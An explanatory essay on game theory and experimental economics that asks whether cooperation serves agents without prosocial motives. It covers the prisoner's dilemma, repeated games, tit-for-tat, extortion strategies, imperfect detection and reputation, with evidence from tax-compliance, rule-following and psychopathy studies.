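# Is cooperation rational for agents who do not care about others?

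## What does it mean to cooperate without caring about others?

Cooperation, as economists and philosophers use the word, means bearing a cost that benefits someone else. Defecting means refusing the cost and keeping the gain. People cooperate every day, often with strangers. A customer pays for a parcel before it arrives, and a seller she will never meet posts it. An employee does a fair day's work while the manager is out. Most people pay most of their taxes. Whether all this depends on people caring about each other is an old question in moral philosophy and economics. Adam Smith thought much of it does not. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he attributed our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has since let people state the question more precisely. Would cooperating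 serve the ends of an agent who can think ahead but has no concern for anyone else and no wish to be fair or to keep rules?

In ordinary life, it is rarely clear why people cooperate, because they have several reasons at once. A butcher who sells bad meat loses customers, may have to pay a fine, and may also feel ashamed. One way to separate these reasons is to study a duty that nobody enforces. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found one in Bavaria, where members of the Protestant church owe a local tax of 5 to 100 euros a year. The tax is legally binding, but the church had never checked payments against income tax records, although it could have. About 20% of members paid at least what they owed. Of the 80% who paid less, 92% paid nothing, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance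 in Germany*, a summary from a research centre that runs policy experiments.

Few of the payers seem to have been paying because they mistakenly feared audits, since letters announcing that nobody would check had only a small effect. Letters that threatened audits did raise payments, almost entirely among members who had been underpaying. But a shorter, clearer letter with no threat also raised the underpayers' payments, by 43%, so some of the 80% had probably been confused or inattentive rather than calculating. A small church levy is also very different from income tax. Still, about a fifth of these people kept paying without enforcement, for some reason other than their own gain.

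A prosocial motive is a reason to act that is not about one's own gain. Concern for others is the obvious example, but fairness, guilt and the wish to follow a norm for its own sake also count. Economists usually work with a related idea, the social preference. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) define it through a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much a person wants them. A selfish person's utility depends only on her own material payoff, U(π₁). With social preferences, it also depends on somebody else's payoff, U(π₁, π₂). This definition includes spite, because a spiteful person's utility also depends on what others get, but spite is not a prosocial motive. The definition also does not obviously cover someone who keeps a rule that affects nobody.

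Many people follow rules even when doing so costs them money and helps no one. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, had online participants move a circle across a screen to a finishing line, past a red traffic light. The participants' money ticked down every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, but also that moving as fast as possible earned the most. Everyone acted alone and anonymously, and jumping the light hurt no one. Between 55% and 70% waited, which cost them roughly half their earnings. Many would have stopped waiting if they had thought that others did not wait or did not mind, but about a fifth kept the rule whatever others did or thought. So an agent without prosocial motives lacks this willingness to follow rules as well as sympathy, and would jump the light.

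Such agents are probably rare among humans. Fehr and Charness review studies that sort people by how they choose between different splits of money. Selfish types made up 5% to 20% of broad population samples and 29% to 58% of student samples. These tests do not measure respect for rules, so the share of people with no prosocial motive at all is presumably even smaller.

Thinking ahead is part of instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends". This definition does not specify what her ends should be. A madman who wants a nuclear war above all else, and knows that pressing a button will start one, is at least coherent when he decides to press it. Likewise, an agent that does not care what happens to it next year makes no instrumental mistake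 by ignoring next year. So later consequences influence a selfish agent only if it can foresee them and cares how they will affect it.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

The standard model of why cooperation is hard for such agents is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a more everyday example. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each would rather have two caps than one, and each decides separately whether to hand theirs over. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same goes for Rose. So both keep their caps, although both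 would have preferred to swap. Trade between strangers has the same structure whenever nothing makes the two sides keep to the deal.

Writers on the game most often use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defection earns more either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Trusting the other player does not change this. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average, while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, and this advantage is largest when the other player is certain to cooperate. Mutual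 defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Each player then earns 1, although both would have earned 3 if they had cooperated.

All this assumes that the numbers stand for everything the player cares about. If they are amounts of money instead, a player may also care about what the other earns. Suppose she puts weight w on the other's earnings and 1 − w on her own, a simple case of the formula that Fehr and Charness use. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5(1 − w) to her and cooperating is worth 3, so she prefers to cooperate if w is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1, so she prefers to cooperate if w is above 0.2. Cooperation therefore dominates when w is above 0.4, and she no longer faces a dilemma.

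Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi that estimated these weights from experiments in which one person decides how to divide money. On average, people gave the other person's earnings a weight of 0.39 when they were ahead and a negative weight when they were behind. Someone with those average weights would be close to indifferent about cheating a cooperator and would certainly defect against a defector. The averages hide a lot of variation, but fairly ordinary amounts of concern do seem able to lead someone to cooperate in a single game, whereas nothing in the game would do so if w were zero.

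The players need not be selfish. Two charities with different causes can face the same table when they try to outspend each other on advertising to the same donors. The problem arises because neither gives any weight to the other's goals.

Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the two did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, pointed out that this result did not make defection irrational in a game played only once. When selfish players will meet again, they may have a reason to cooperate, because what they do now can affect later rounds.

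### The argument from foresight

Put in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the gains from cooperation come from relations that continue, such as jobs, regular customers and suppliers.
2. Agents who cheat lose those relations.
3. An agent with foresight sees this, and counts the loss as part of the price of cheating.
4. So it cooperates.

Strategic cooperation is cooperation that an agent chooses because it expects to benefit later. For example, a shop assistant could take 50 euros from the till, but the owner will dismiss him if she notices. If his job is worth 20,000 euros more to him than the best alternative, even a 1% chance that she notices costs him 200 euros on average, four times what he would steal. This gives him a reason not to steal even if he doesn't like her or think theft is wrong.

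How much of life the argument covers depends on how much continuing relations matter and whether there is enforcement. Continuing relations matter a lot in employment and very little in a roadside sale to a tourist. Cheats lose their relations only where somebody notices the cheating and punishes it, by retaliating, spreading the word, shutting the cheat out or going to court. The Bavarian church did none of this, and most of its members cheated, as the argument would lead us to expect.

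Fehr and Charness note that selfish players in group experiments have an incentive to cooperate if cooperative players punish defectors. A purely selfish player would not punish anyone when doing so only leaves the punisher worse off. In that case, the selfish player's cooperation depends on other players' prosocial motives.

The last step of the argument is also too strong as it stands. The earlier steps imply only that the agent cooperates when it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. If the shop assistant has already handed in his notice, or knows that nobody counts the till, the same foresight gives him a reason to cheat.

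People who find the argument convincing tend to conflate three claims: that cooperation can be in a selfish agent's interest, that such an agent will in fact cooperate, and that others can rely on it to do so. The payoffs determine whether cooperation is in the agent's interest, but whether the agent will cooperate depends on how it makes decisions. Gächter and colleagues ran a version of the traffic-light task in which anyone who jumped the light had a 90% chance of losing all the money at stake. Waiting was clearly the better bet, and it also preserved a small donation to charity, yet only 78% waited. The other 22% broke the rule against their own financial interest, perhaps because they wanted to gamble or to defy the rule.

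Relying on someone requires still more. The shop owner has to know what the assistant's incentives are and expect them to last. If he is honest only to keep his job, he may stop being honest when he gets a better offer, and she may not hear about the offer. The church members who had been paying more than they owed were steadier in this respect, since the threat of an audit made no significant difference to what they paid. But a supplier with a strong and stable interest in repeat orders may well be more dependable than a well-meaning friend who forgets things.

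### Psychopathic traits as a stand-in

Researchers cannot remove a person's prosocial motives to see how much cooperation is left, so they can instead study people whose prosocial motives already seem weak, such as those with strong psychopathic traits. These traits have two components. The callous component is a lack of empathy and guilt, together with a readiness to manipulate others. The impulsive component includes poor self-control, thrill-seeking and neglect of consequences.

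Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, describe two common ways to measure psychopathy. A trained clinician can score the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised from an interview and official records. Its twenty items include lack of remorse and conning others, but also impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term plans. The cheaper method is the Levenson scale, on which people rate their agreement with 26 statements, sixteen measuring callousness and ten measuring impulsivity. A high score is not the same as a criminal record, and only a minority of prisoners are psychopathic.

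In theory, the selfish but prudent agent closely matches a person with a strong callous component and a weak impulsive one, since the callous component is close to an absence of prosocial motives and the impulsive component is close to an absence of foresight. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, describes people of roughly this type as "amoral calculators" and compares them to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory. She means what psychologists call subclinical cases, people who are detached and manipulative but lead fairly orderly lives. Clinical cases usually score high on antisocial and impulsive behaviour as well. Her claim that amoral calculators' instrumental rationality is intact is therefore true partly because she excludes the erratic cases.

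Feelings may also help people act prudently. Nerantzi recounts the case of Elliot, a businessman who became emotionally numb after a tumour and surgery damaged his frontal lobe. Afterwards Elliot, a patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, could hardly choose a time for a doctor's appointment, took irrational risks and had no patience for delayed rewards. He was not a psychopath, and an injury like his affects many things at once, but his case is a reason to doubt that having less feeling simply makes a person think more clearly.

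Psychologists mostly regard psychopathy as a matter of degree, so a "high" group may be high only relative to its sample. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, recruited their high group from the top quarter of 448 male students. This group averaged 40 on the callous items, the midpoint of a scale that runs from 16 to 64, while the low group averaged 26. A typical member of the high group was about as likely to reject a callous statement as to accept it, which is some way short of not caring about anyone. The high group also scored higher on the impulsive items (26 against 18.5), so either callousness or impulsiveness could explain a difference in how the two groups play.

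Even a very callous person may have reasons to cooperate other than gain. Someone who feels little of a stranger's distress can still be loyal to a brother or follow a rule because it is the rule. Other people depart from self-interest out of spite, giving up money to leave somebody else with less. Among the prisoners whom Balafoutas and colleagues studied, those who made spiteful choices tended to score higher on the impulsive items. When a callous but self-controlled person cooperates, the reason may be prudence, or it may be some remaining concern for others or respect for rules. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by varying how much the person gains by cooperating and seeing whether the person's behavior changes.

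## When does repetition make cooperation the selfish choice?

Bill and Rose kept their caps because neither had anything to gain from the other afterwards. Suppose instead that they meet every week with something new to swap. They are now in a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game many times and each can respond to what the other did before. Both are still selfish, but Rose now has to consider how keeping her cap this week will affect her swaps in later weeks.

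How much that matters depends on her discount factor, δ (delta), which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to the next round relative to this one. It combines her patience with the chance that there is a next round. If she values a point next week at 0.99 of a point today, and there is a 90% chance that she and Bill will meet again, her δ is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two habits that people have explained this way: villagers are more courteous than city dwellers, and customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten when δ is 0.9.

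### What one defection costs

The harshest way for Bill to respond is a strategy that game theorists call grim. He cooperates until Rose defects, and then defects forever. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If Rose always cooperates, she gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

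If she defects now, she gets T once and P ever after:

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points to Rose and defecting 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting 5.4, so she should keep her cap. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) derive the same condition and note that grim is the strongest punishment available. So below the threshold, no threat from Bill would get a selfish Rose to cooperate in every round.

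A selfish Bill would also carry out the threat. Once he expects Rose to defect in every later round, defecting is his best reply, so he doesn't need to want revenge. But the punishment makes each of them lose 2 points a round, which gives both good reason to agree on a fresh start. If Rose expects Bill to agree to one, the threat will do much less to deter her from defecting.

The threshold can be much higher with other payoffs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes a version from the 1960s with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50. Its threshold is 49/51, or about 0.96, so the game must last more than 25 rounds on average. This version produced the least cooperation of the seven the experimenters tried.

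The formula also assumes that the temptation is the same in every round. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, a defector loses 18 points in later rounds to permanent retaliation. If cheating in some round gains more than 18 points over cooperating, a selfish player should cheat then, however long the relationship has lasted. A shop assistant who has left the till alone for years may have good reason to empty it on the one night when it is unusually full.

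### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Someone who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Steady cooperation is at least as good for that player only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ has to be at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat punishes defection less than grim does, so the other player must be more patient for cooperation to be the selfish choice.

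A far-sighted player may also not want to retaliate. Suppose Bill and Rose both play tit-for-tat, and Rose defects once by mistake. If Bill retaliates, they take turns defecting, and he gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If he overlooks the mistake, he gets 3 every time, which is better when δ is above 2/3. So whenever the threat of tit-for-tat would keep a player cooperating (apart from the borderline case), retaliating is worse than forgiving a single slip. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium with itself but not a subgame-perfect one, meaning that the two strategies do not remain best replies after every possible history.

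Tit-for-tat is famous because of two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. For the first, he invited researchers to submit programs, and each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the most points won. The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that constant mutual cooperation would have earned. Axelrod then published an analysis and held a second tournament with a field of 63, this time without telling entrants how long the matches would be, and tit-for-tat won again.

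The results are relevant to selfish agents because the entrants were competing for points. In the first tournament, the eight best programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are not the first to defect. But how well a program does depends on which programs it plays against. If the other programs had all ignored their opponents' moves, constant defection would have scored highest.

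In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of the tournament's entries to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. A more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so Borufsen's strategy could have won with different luck. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from the decades since, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

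Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner. It wins tournaments by doing fairly well with nearly everyone while its rivals do badly with each other. Rapoport and colleagues (Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol, who submitted tit-for-tat) used the scores from the first tournament to work out what would have happened if the 15 programs had first played in three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, and two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. Both had beaten tit-for-tat by 600 to 595 in their matches with it. Those scores result from cooperating for 198 rounds and then defecting in the last two, which was possible because the length of the match was known in advance.

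*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in tens of thousands of tournaments with different entrants, lengths and error rates. No strategy did well in all of them. Most of the top performers in standard tournaments were developed by machine learning, and these tended to cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones. So a selfish player does well to return cooperation and punish defection when many others do the same, but the tournaments do not show that selfish players would end up among such opponents.

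### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is only one of many equilibria in a long game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the folk theorem for "individually rational" outcomes, in which each player gets more than the worst payoff the others can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma this worst payoff is 1, since a player who always defects never gets less. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that they can reach by some mixture of moves and that gives each of them more than 1.

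James Friedman had earlier proved a version with a simple argument. The players follow any plan that gives each of them more than the one-shot equilibrium would, and if anyone deviates, they all return to that equilibrium forever. If the players are patient enough, the loss from this punishment outweighs any brief gain from deviating. For the prisoner's dilemma, this already covers every achievable pair of payoffs in which both players get more than 1. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to games in which the worst punishment is more severe than the one-shot equilibrium and hurts the punishers too. In their version, players punish for a limited number of rounds, and anyone who fails to do their part is punished next.

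Repetition can also sustain a very lopsided deal, in which Rose hands over her cap every week and Bill hands over his only every other week. Rose averages 1.5 points a round and Bill averages 4. If either of them breaks the deal, both keep their caps from then on. Rose is most tempted to break it in the weeks when Bill is due to cooperate, because she could then take 5 points. By the same calculation as before, she does at least as well by keeping the deal if 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which means a δ of at least about 0.84. This deal therefore requires more patience than an equal one, which is possible from δ = 0.5. The foresight that makes Rose willing to cooperate can also make her accept poor terms, because 1.5 points a round is still better than the 1 she would get if the deal broke down.

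Constant defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If Bill will defect whatever Rose does, she only loses by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the large number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". The theorem shows only that selfish players can sustain cooperation, and in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, players often did not sustain it.

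Rose doesn't know which strategy Bill is using. Suppose she thinks he plays grim with probability p and otherwise always defects. If he plays grim, cooperating rather than defecting gains her (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) points over the whole game. If he always defects, cooperating loses her 1 point in the first round, after which she defects too. At δ = 0.6 the possible gain is also 1 point, so cooperating is in her interest only if p is at least 50%. Economists call cooperation "risk-dominant" when δ is 0.6 or higher. At δ = 0.9 the possible gain is 16 points, and a p of 6% is enough.

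So in long relationships, a selfish player should usually be willing to try cooperating once, even with a partner she has little faith in. This is a stronger argument for cooperation than the 0.5 threshold alone, but it assumes that constant defection and grim are the only possible strategies.

### Extortion

Until 2012, many game theorists assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split on a partner who was free to respond in any way. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that do so. Each one consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. One of their examples is as follows:

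| Result of the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

These numbers guarantee that, in the long run, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. The partner cannot change this ratio, even with a longer memory. He can only change how many points they both score, and he scores the most by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and she averages about 3.73 points per round to his 1.91. A partner who adjusts his behaviour towards whatever earns him more points will end up always cooperating.

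The extortioner could set the ratio higher than 3. But as the ratio rises, the partner's best payoff falls towards 1, which he could get by always defecting, so a very high ratio gives him almost no reason to cooperate. At a ratio of 1, the family of strategies includes tit-for-tat.

A partner who realizes he is being extorted can instead refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms, though this lowers both their payoffs. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing helps only if the extortioner is paying attention and can change her strategy. Otherwise, a selfish partner does best to give in.

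Her power comes from this commitment, because extorting is not her best reply to a partner who cooperates whatever she does. She would earn more, 5 a round, by always defecting. So extortion and unconditional cooperation are not an equilibrium, although the folk theorem implies that patient players have some other equilibrium with the same split of payoffs.

Extortioners do badly when they meet each other. If each one's surplus over 1 has to be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so the two are stuck in mutual defection. Glynatsi and colleagues found that such strategies usually did poorly in tournaments, probably because they try to exploit everyone and cannot settle into mutual cooperation with strong opponents. They also do poorly in evolving populations, because a successful extortioner soon meets its own copies. The tournament winners showed some extortionate behaviour,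 but less than a full extortioner would.

How well extortion works against a single partner depends on who adapts. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) identifies "unbending" strategies that can lead an extortioner to accept fair terms as she tries to improve her own payoff. But *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) finds that extortioners resist a partner's attempts to discipline them for longer if they earn a bonus for being ahead. A selfish agent can therefore find it worthwhile to cooperate even when its partner doesn't get a fair share.

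### Cheating that goes unnoticed

So far, each player has seen exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that Bill notices each of Rose's defections with probability q, and that he defects forever once he notices one. By cheating once, she gains T − R now. With probability q, she then loses R − P in every later round, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) to her today. Cooperating pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, or

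δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

If q is 1, this condition reduces to the earlier threshold. With the usual payoffs, R − P and T − R are both 2, so the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, Rose gains by cheating if Bill notices it less than one time in nine. The same cut-off applies if she plans to cheat every week until he catches her. When q is exactly 1/9, always cheating and never cheating are both worth 30 points.

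The table below shows how quickly both requirements fall as the future becomes more important. The third column assumes the partner may be a constant defector but notices every defection. The last column assumes the partner certainly plays grim but may miss a defection.

| δ | Average number of rounds, if δ is only the chance of another round | Chance the partner is playing grim that makes cooperating worthwhile | Chance of detection that makes cooperating worthwhile |
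|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

In a long relation, even a partner who misses most of the cheating can deter a selfish player from it (last column), because a single discovery ends cooperation for good. This result depends heavily on the severity of the punishment. If Bill defected only once in reply, Rose would lose at most 3 points in the next round, worth 2.7 to her today at δ = 0.9. He would then have to notice about three in four of her defections to deter her from taking the gain of 2.

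The model also fits some kinds of cheating better than others. Rose's partner would normally notice that he had handed over a cap and received nothing. Hidden defection is more plausible when the victim cannot tell cheating from bad luck, as when a mechanic replaces a part that was still good, or when the loss is spread over so many people that nobody investigates. The model also uses a single value of q, although a real cheat can often choose occasions when detection is least likely.

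### Mistakes

Innocent people sometimes look guilty because a parcel gets lost in the post or a supplier falls ill. If Bill plays grim and treats every missing parcel as a defection, an accident will eventually end the relationship.

Such accidents also make cheating more attractive. Suppose that in each round there is a 5% chance that Bill wrongly concludes that Rose has defected. Because the relationship may then break down whatever she does, her discount factor in effect drops from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.95, and she stands to lose about 12.4 points instead of 18. Cooperating also protects her less, since it lowers the chance of retaliation from q only to 5%, not to zero. Together, these two effects nearly double the detection rate needed to keep her honest, from 11% to 21%.

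Tit-for-tat does not defect forever after one mistake, but it has trouble restoring cooperation. After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. This continues until another mistake, which may return them to cooperation or lead them both to defect. In an endless game, they spend a quarter of their time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns defecting, for an average of 2.25 points, the same as two players who toss coins. This is true however rare the mistakes are, as long as they sometimes happen, because rarer mistakes only make each phase last longer.

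The obvious remedy is to forgive some defections, but a selfish partner will take advantage of someone who forgives too many. Suppose Bill plays tit-for-tat but overlooks each defection with probability f. If Rose defects once, she gains 2 extra points now and loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − f. At δ = 0.9, her expected loss is worth 2.7(1 − f) points now, so she has no reason to defect as long as this is at least 2. Bill can therefore overlook at most about a quarter of her defections.

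In the tournaments that Glynatsi and colleagues ran, errors changed which strategies won. Several of the most successful strategies in noisy tournaments had been built or trained for noise. Some winners of error-free tournaments never cooperated after the other player defected, but few winners of noisy tournaments did this. The winners of noisy tournaments still cooperated much less overall than the winners of error-free ones, so forgiveness repairs only some of the damage from mistakes.

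Greater patience doesn't always solve the problem either. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin on games in which players can't see each other's moves, only results that depend partly on chance. In some of these games, completely patient players can achieve outcomes that very patient players cannot.

### A known last round

All the calculations so far assume that there might always be another round. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described what can happen when there won't be. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each would gain if they helped each other with the harvest. But the farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return the help once his own was in. His neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and, Hume writes, "both of us lose our harvests".

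The same reasoning applies to longer relations. Suppose Bill and Rose know that they will meet exactly ten times. In round 10 there is no later round to influence, so both defect. In round 9, they know that they will both defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so they defect there too. The same holds for round 8, and so on back to the first round. They end up with 10 points each when they could have had 30. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and it also works for a thousand rounds. Patience makes no difference. The players defect because they foresee the end, and if they never thought about it, they would have no reason to start defecting.

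Almost every relationship has to end some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a shopkeeper and a customer who can work out that they will never make more than a trillion transactions, since the shopkeeper can't make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years. In practice, this upper limit is not enough to start them reasoning backwards from the trillionth transaction, because neither knows which transaction will be the last.

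The argument does work, though, if both players know exactly how the chance of another meeting will decline. From some point on, that chance will be too low to deter defection. If both can calculate when, and each knows that the other can, they should defect from that point and therefore from the beginning. Cooperation survives here because nobody can calculate that point. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves the related result that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that both players know something, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

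Cooperation can last for a while in a game with a fixed end if players learn by imitation. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but strategies that exploited it eventually wiped it out. Axelrod had found cooperation more durable in a similar simulation. Nachbar attributes the difference to Axelrod's limited set of strategies, under which constant defection was not an equilibrium.

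### Doubt about the other player

Backward induction also works only if each player is certain that the other is rational and selfish, even after a hundred rounds in which the other has cooperated, contrary to the prediction. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about this is enough to restore cooperation.

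In their model, Rose is selfish and rational, but Bill thinks there is a small probability ε that she can only play tit-for-tat. They both know how many rounds there will be. Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. The usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 then become 2, 1, 0 and −½. The argument goes like this:

1. If Rose defects after Bill has cooperated, she proves that she is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. Her defection earns her at most 2 points, with nothing to follow.
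2. If she has not given herself away, Bill can cooperate until she first defects. With n rounds left, this earns him n points if she really is a tit-for-tat player and costs him at most ½ if she isn't. On average he gets at least εn − ½, which grows with the number of rounds.
3. By imitating tit-for-tat, Rose gets almost the same total as Bill, because the two can never be more than one unanswered defection apart. So her expected payoff from keeping up the act also grows with n.
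4. When enough rounds are left, keeping up the act is worth more than the 2 points from dropping it.

With these payoffs, Rose is certain to imitate a tit-for-tat player while more than 6/ε + 2 rounds remain, where ε is the probability Bill assigns to her being one. If ε is 10%, she does so until at most 62 rounds remain, which is more than nine-tenths of a 1,000-round game. If ε is only 1%, the figure is 602 rounds. Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are loose, so the real end phase may be much shorter. More importantly, the upper limit on the number of rounds with any defection doesn't rise with the length of the game.

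Cooperation can survive even if Bill knows that Rose is a selfish calculator, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She then has a reason to keep imitating tit-for-tat, and he has a reason to act as though he believed her, since both earn more that way. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation still survives until near the end with further layers of this kind (she knows that he knows, but he isn't sure that she does). It collapses only when Rose's selfishness is common knowledge.

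They also considered the case where each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation until the last few rounds is again an equilibrium, but only if both players have this doubt about each other. Constant defection is an equilibrium too, so each player must also expect the other to cooperate. A chance that the partner is a committed reciprocator therefore supports cooperation more strongly than a chance that she merely enjoys it.

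But why should Bill suspect tit-for-tat rather than something else? Fudenberg and Maskin proved that if people suspect the right kind of "irrational" player, even an arbitrarily small suspicion can produce any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game. If Bill thought Rose might be the type who stubbornly insists on a lopsided deal, a selfish Rose could have reason to imitate that type instead. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman tries to explain the suspicion rather than assume it, using a model in which rational players and tit-for-tat players evolve side by side. If some players really are reciprocators, Bill has good reason to wonder whether Rose is one of them, and a selfish Rose can profit from his uncertainty.

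## Do people cooperate because it pays or because they care?

Selfish players can sustain cooperation if they expect to meet again. To test whether ordinary people cooperate for this reason, economists have made cooperation more or less profitable and watched who still cooperates.

### What happens when the future is worth more

Experimenters can't run an endless game, so they end it at random. After each round, they use a die or a computer to determine whether the same two players continue, and the players know the odds. Since a session lasts only an hour or two, the players' patience hardly matters, and the probability of another round serves as δ.

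The first experiments of this kind were discouraging. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found that 19% of players opened with cooperation when δ was about 0.1, and only 36% did when it was about 0.9. But their subjects played a single game in each condition, against a fixed program, and did not earn money in proportion to their points. Later experimenters let people play many games against each other, and the effect of δ grew with practice. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pool the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers. They estimate that, with payoffs like Roth and Murnighan's, the same increase in δ raises first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth.

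Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students in Los Angeles play for money, with a new partner in every game. Once they had played a few games, they cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games, 27% of the time when the chance of another round (δ) was 0.5, and about 38% of the time when it was 0.75. People might be friendlier to someone they will deal with for longer, so he also ran games of exactly two or four rounds, the same average lengths as the games that ended by chance. Not knowing which round would be the last increased cooperation even when average length was the same. In the first round, 46% cooperated at δ = 0.75, compared with 35% in the four-round games, and by the fourth round, 35% did, compared with 11%.

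He also compared two similar payoff tables. Selfish players could sustain mutual cooperation only if δ was at least 0.45 in one table and 0.54 in the other. With δ set at 0.5, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds under the first table and 3% under the second. This gap doesn't appear to come from the smaller sacrifice that kindness required under the first table, where a defector gained less by cheating a cooperator. That smaller sacrifice should also have raised cooperation in one-shot games, but the first table produced slightly less cooperation there than the second.

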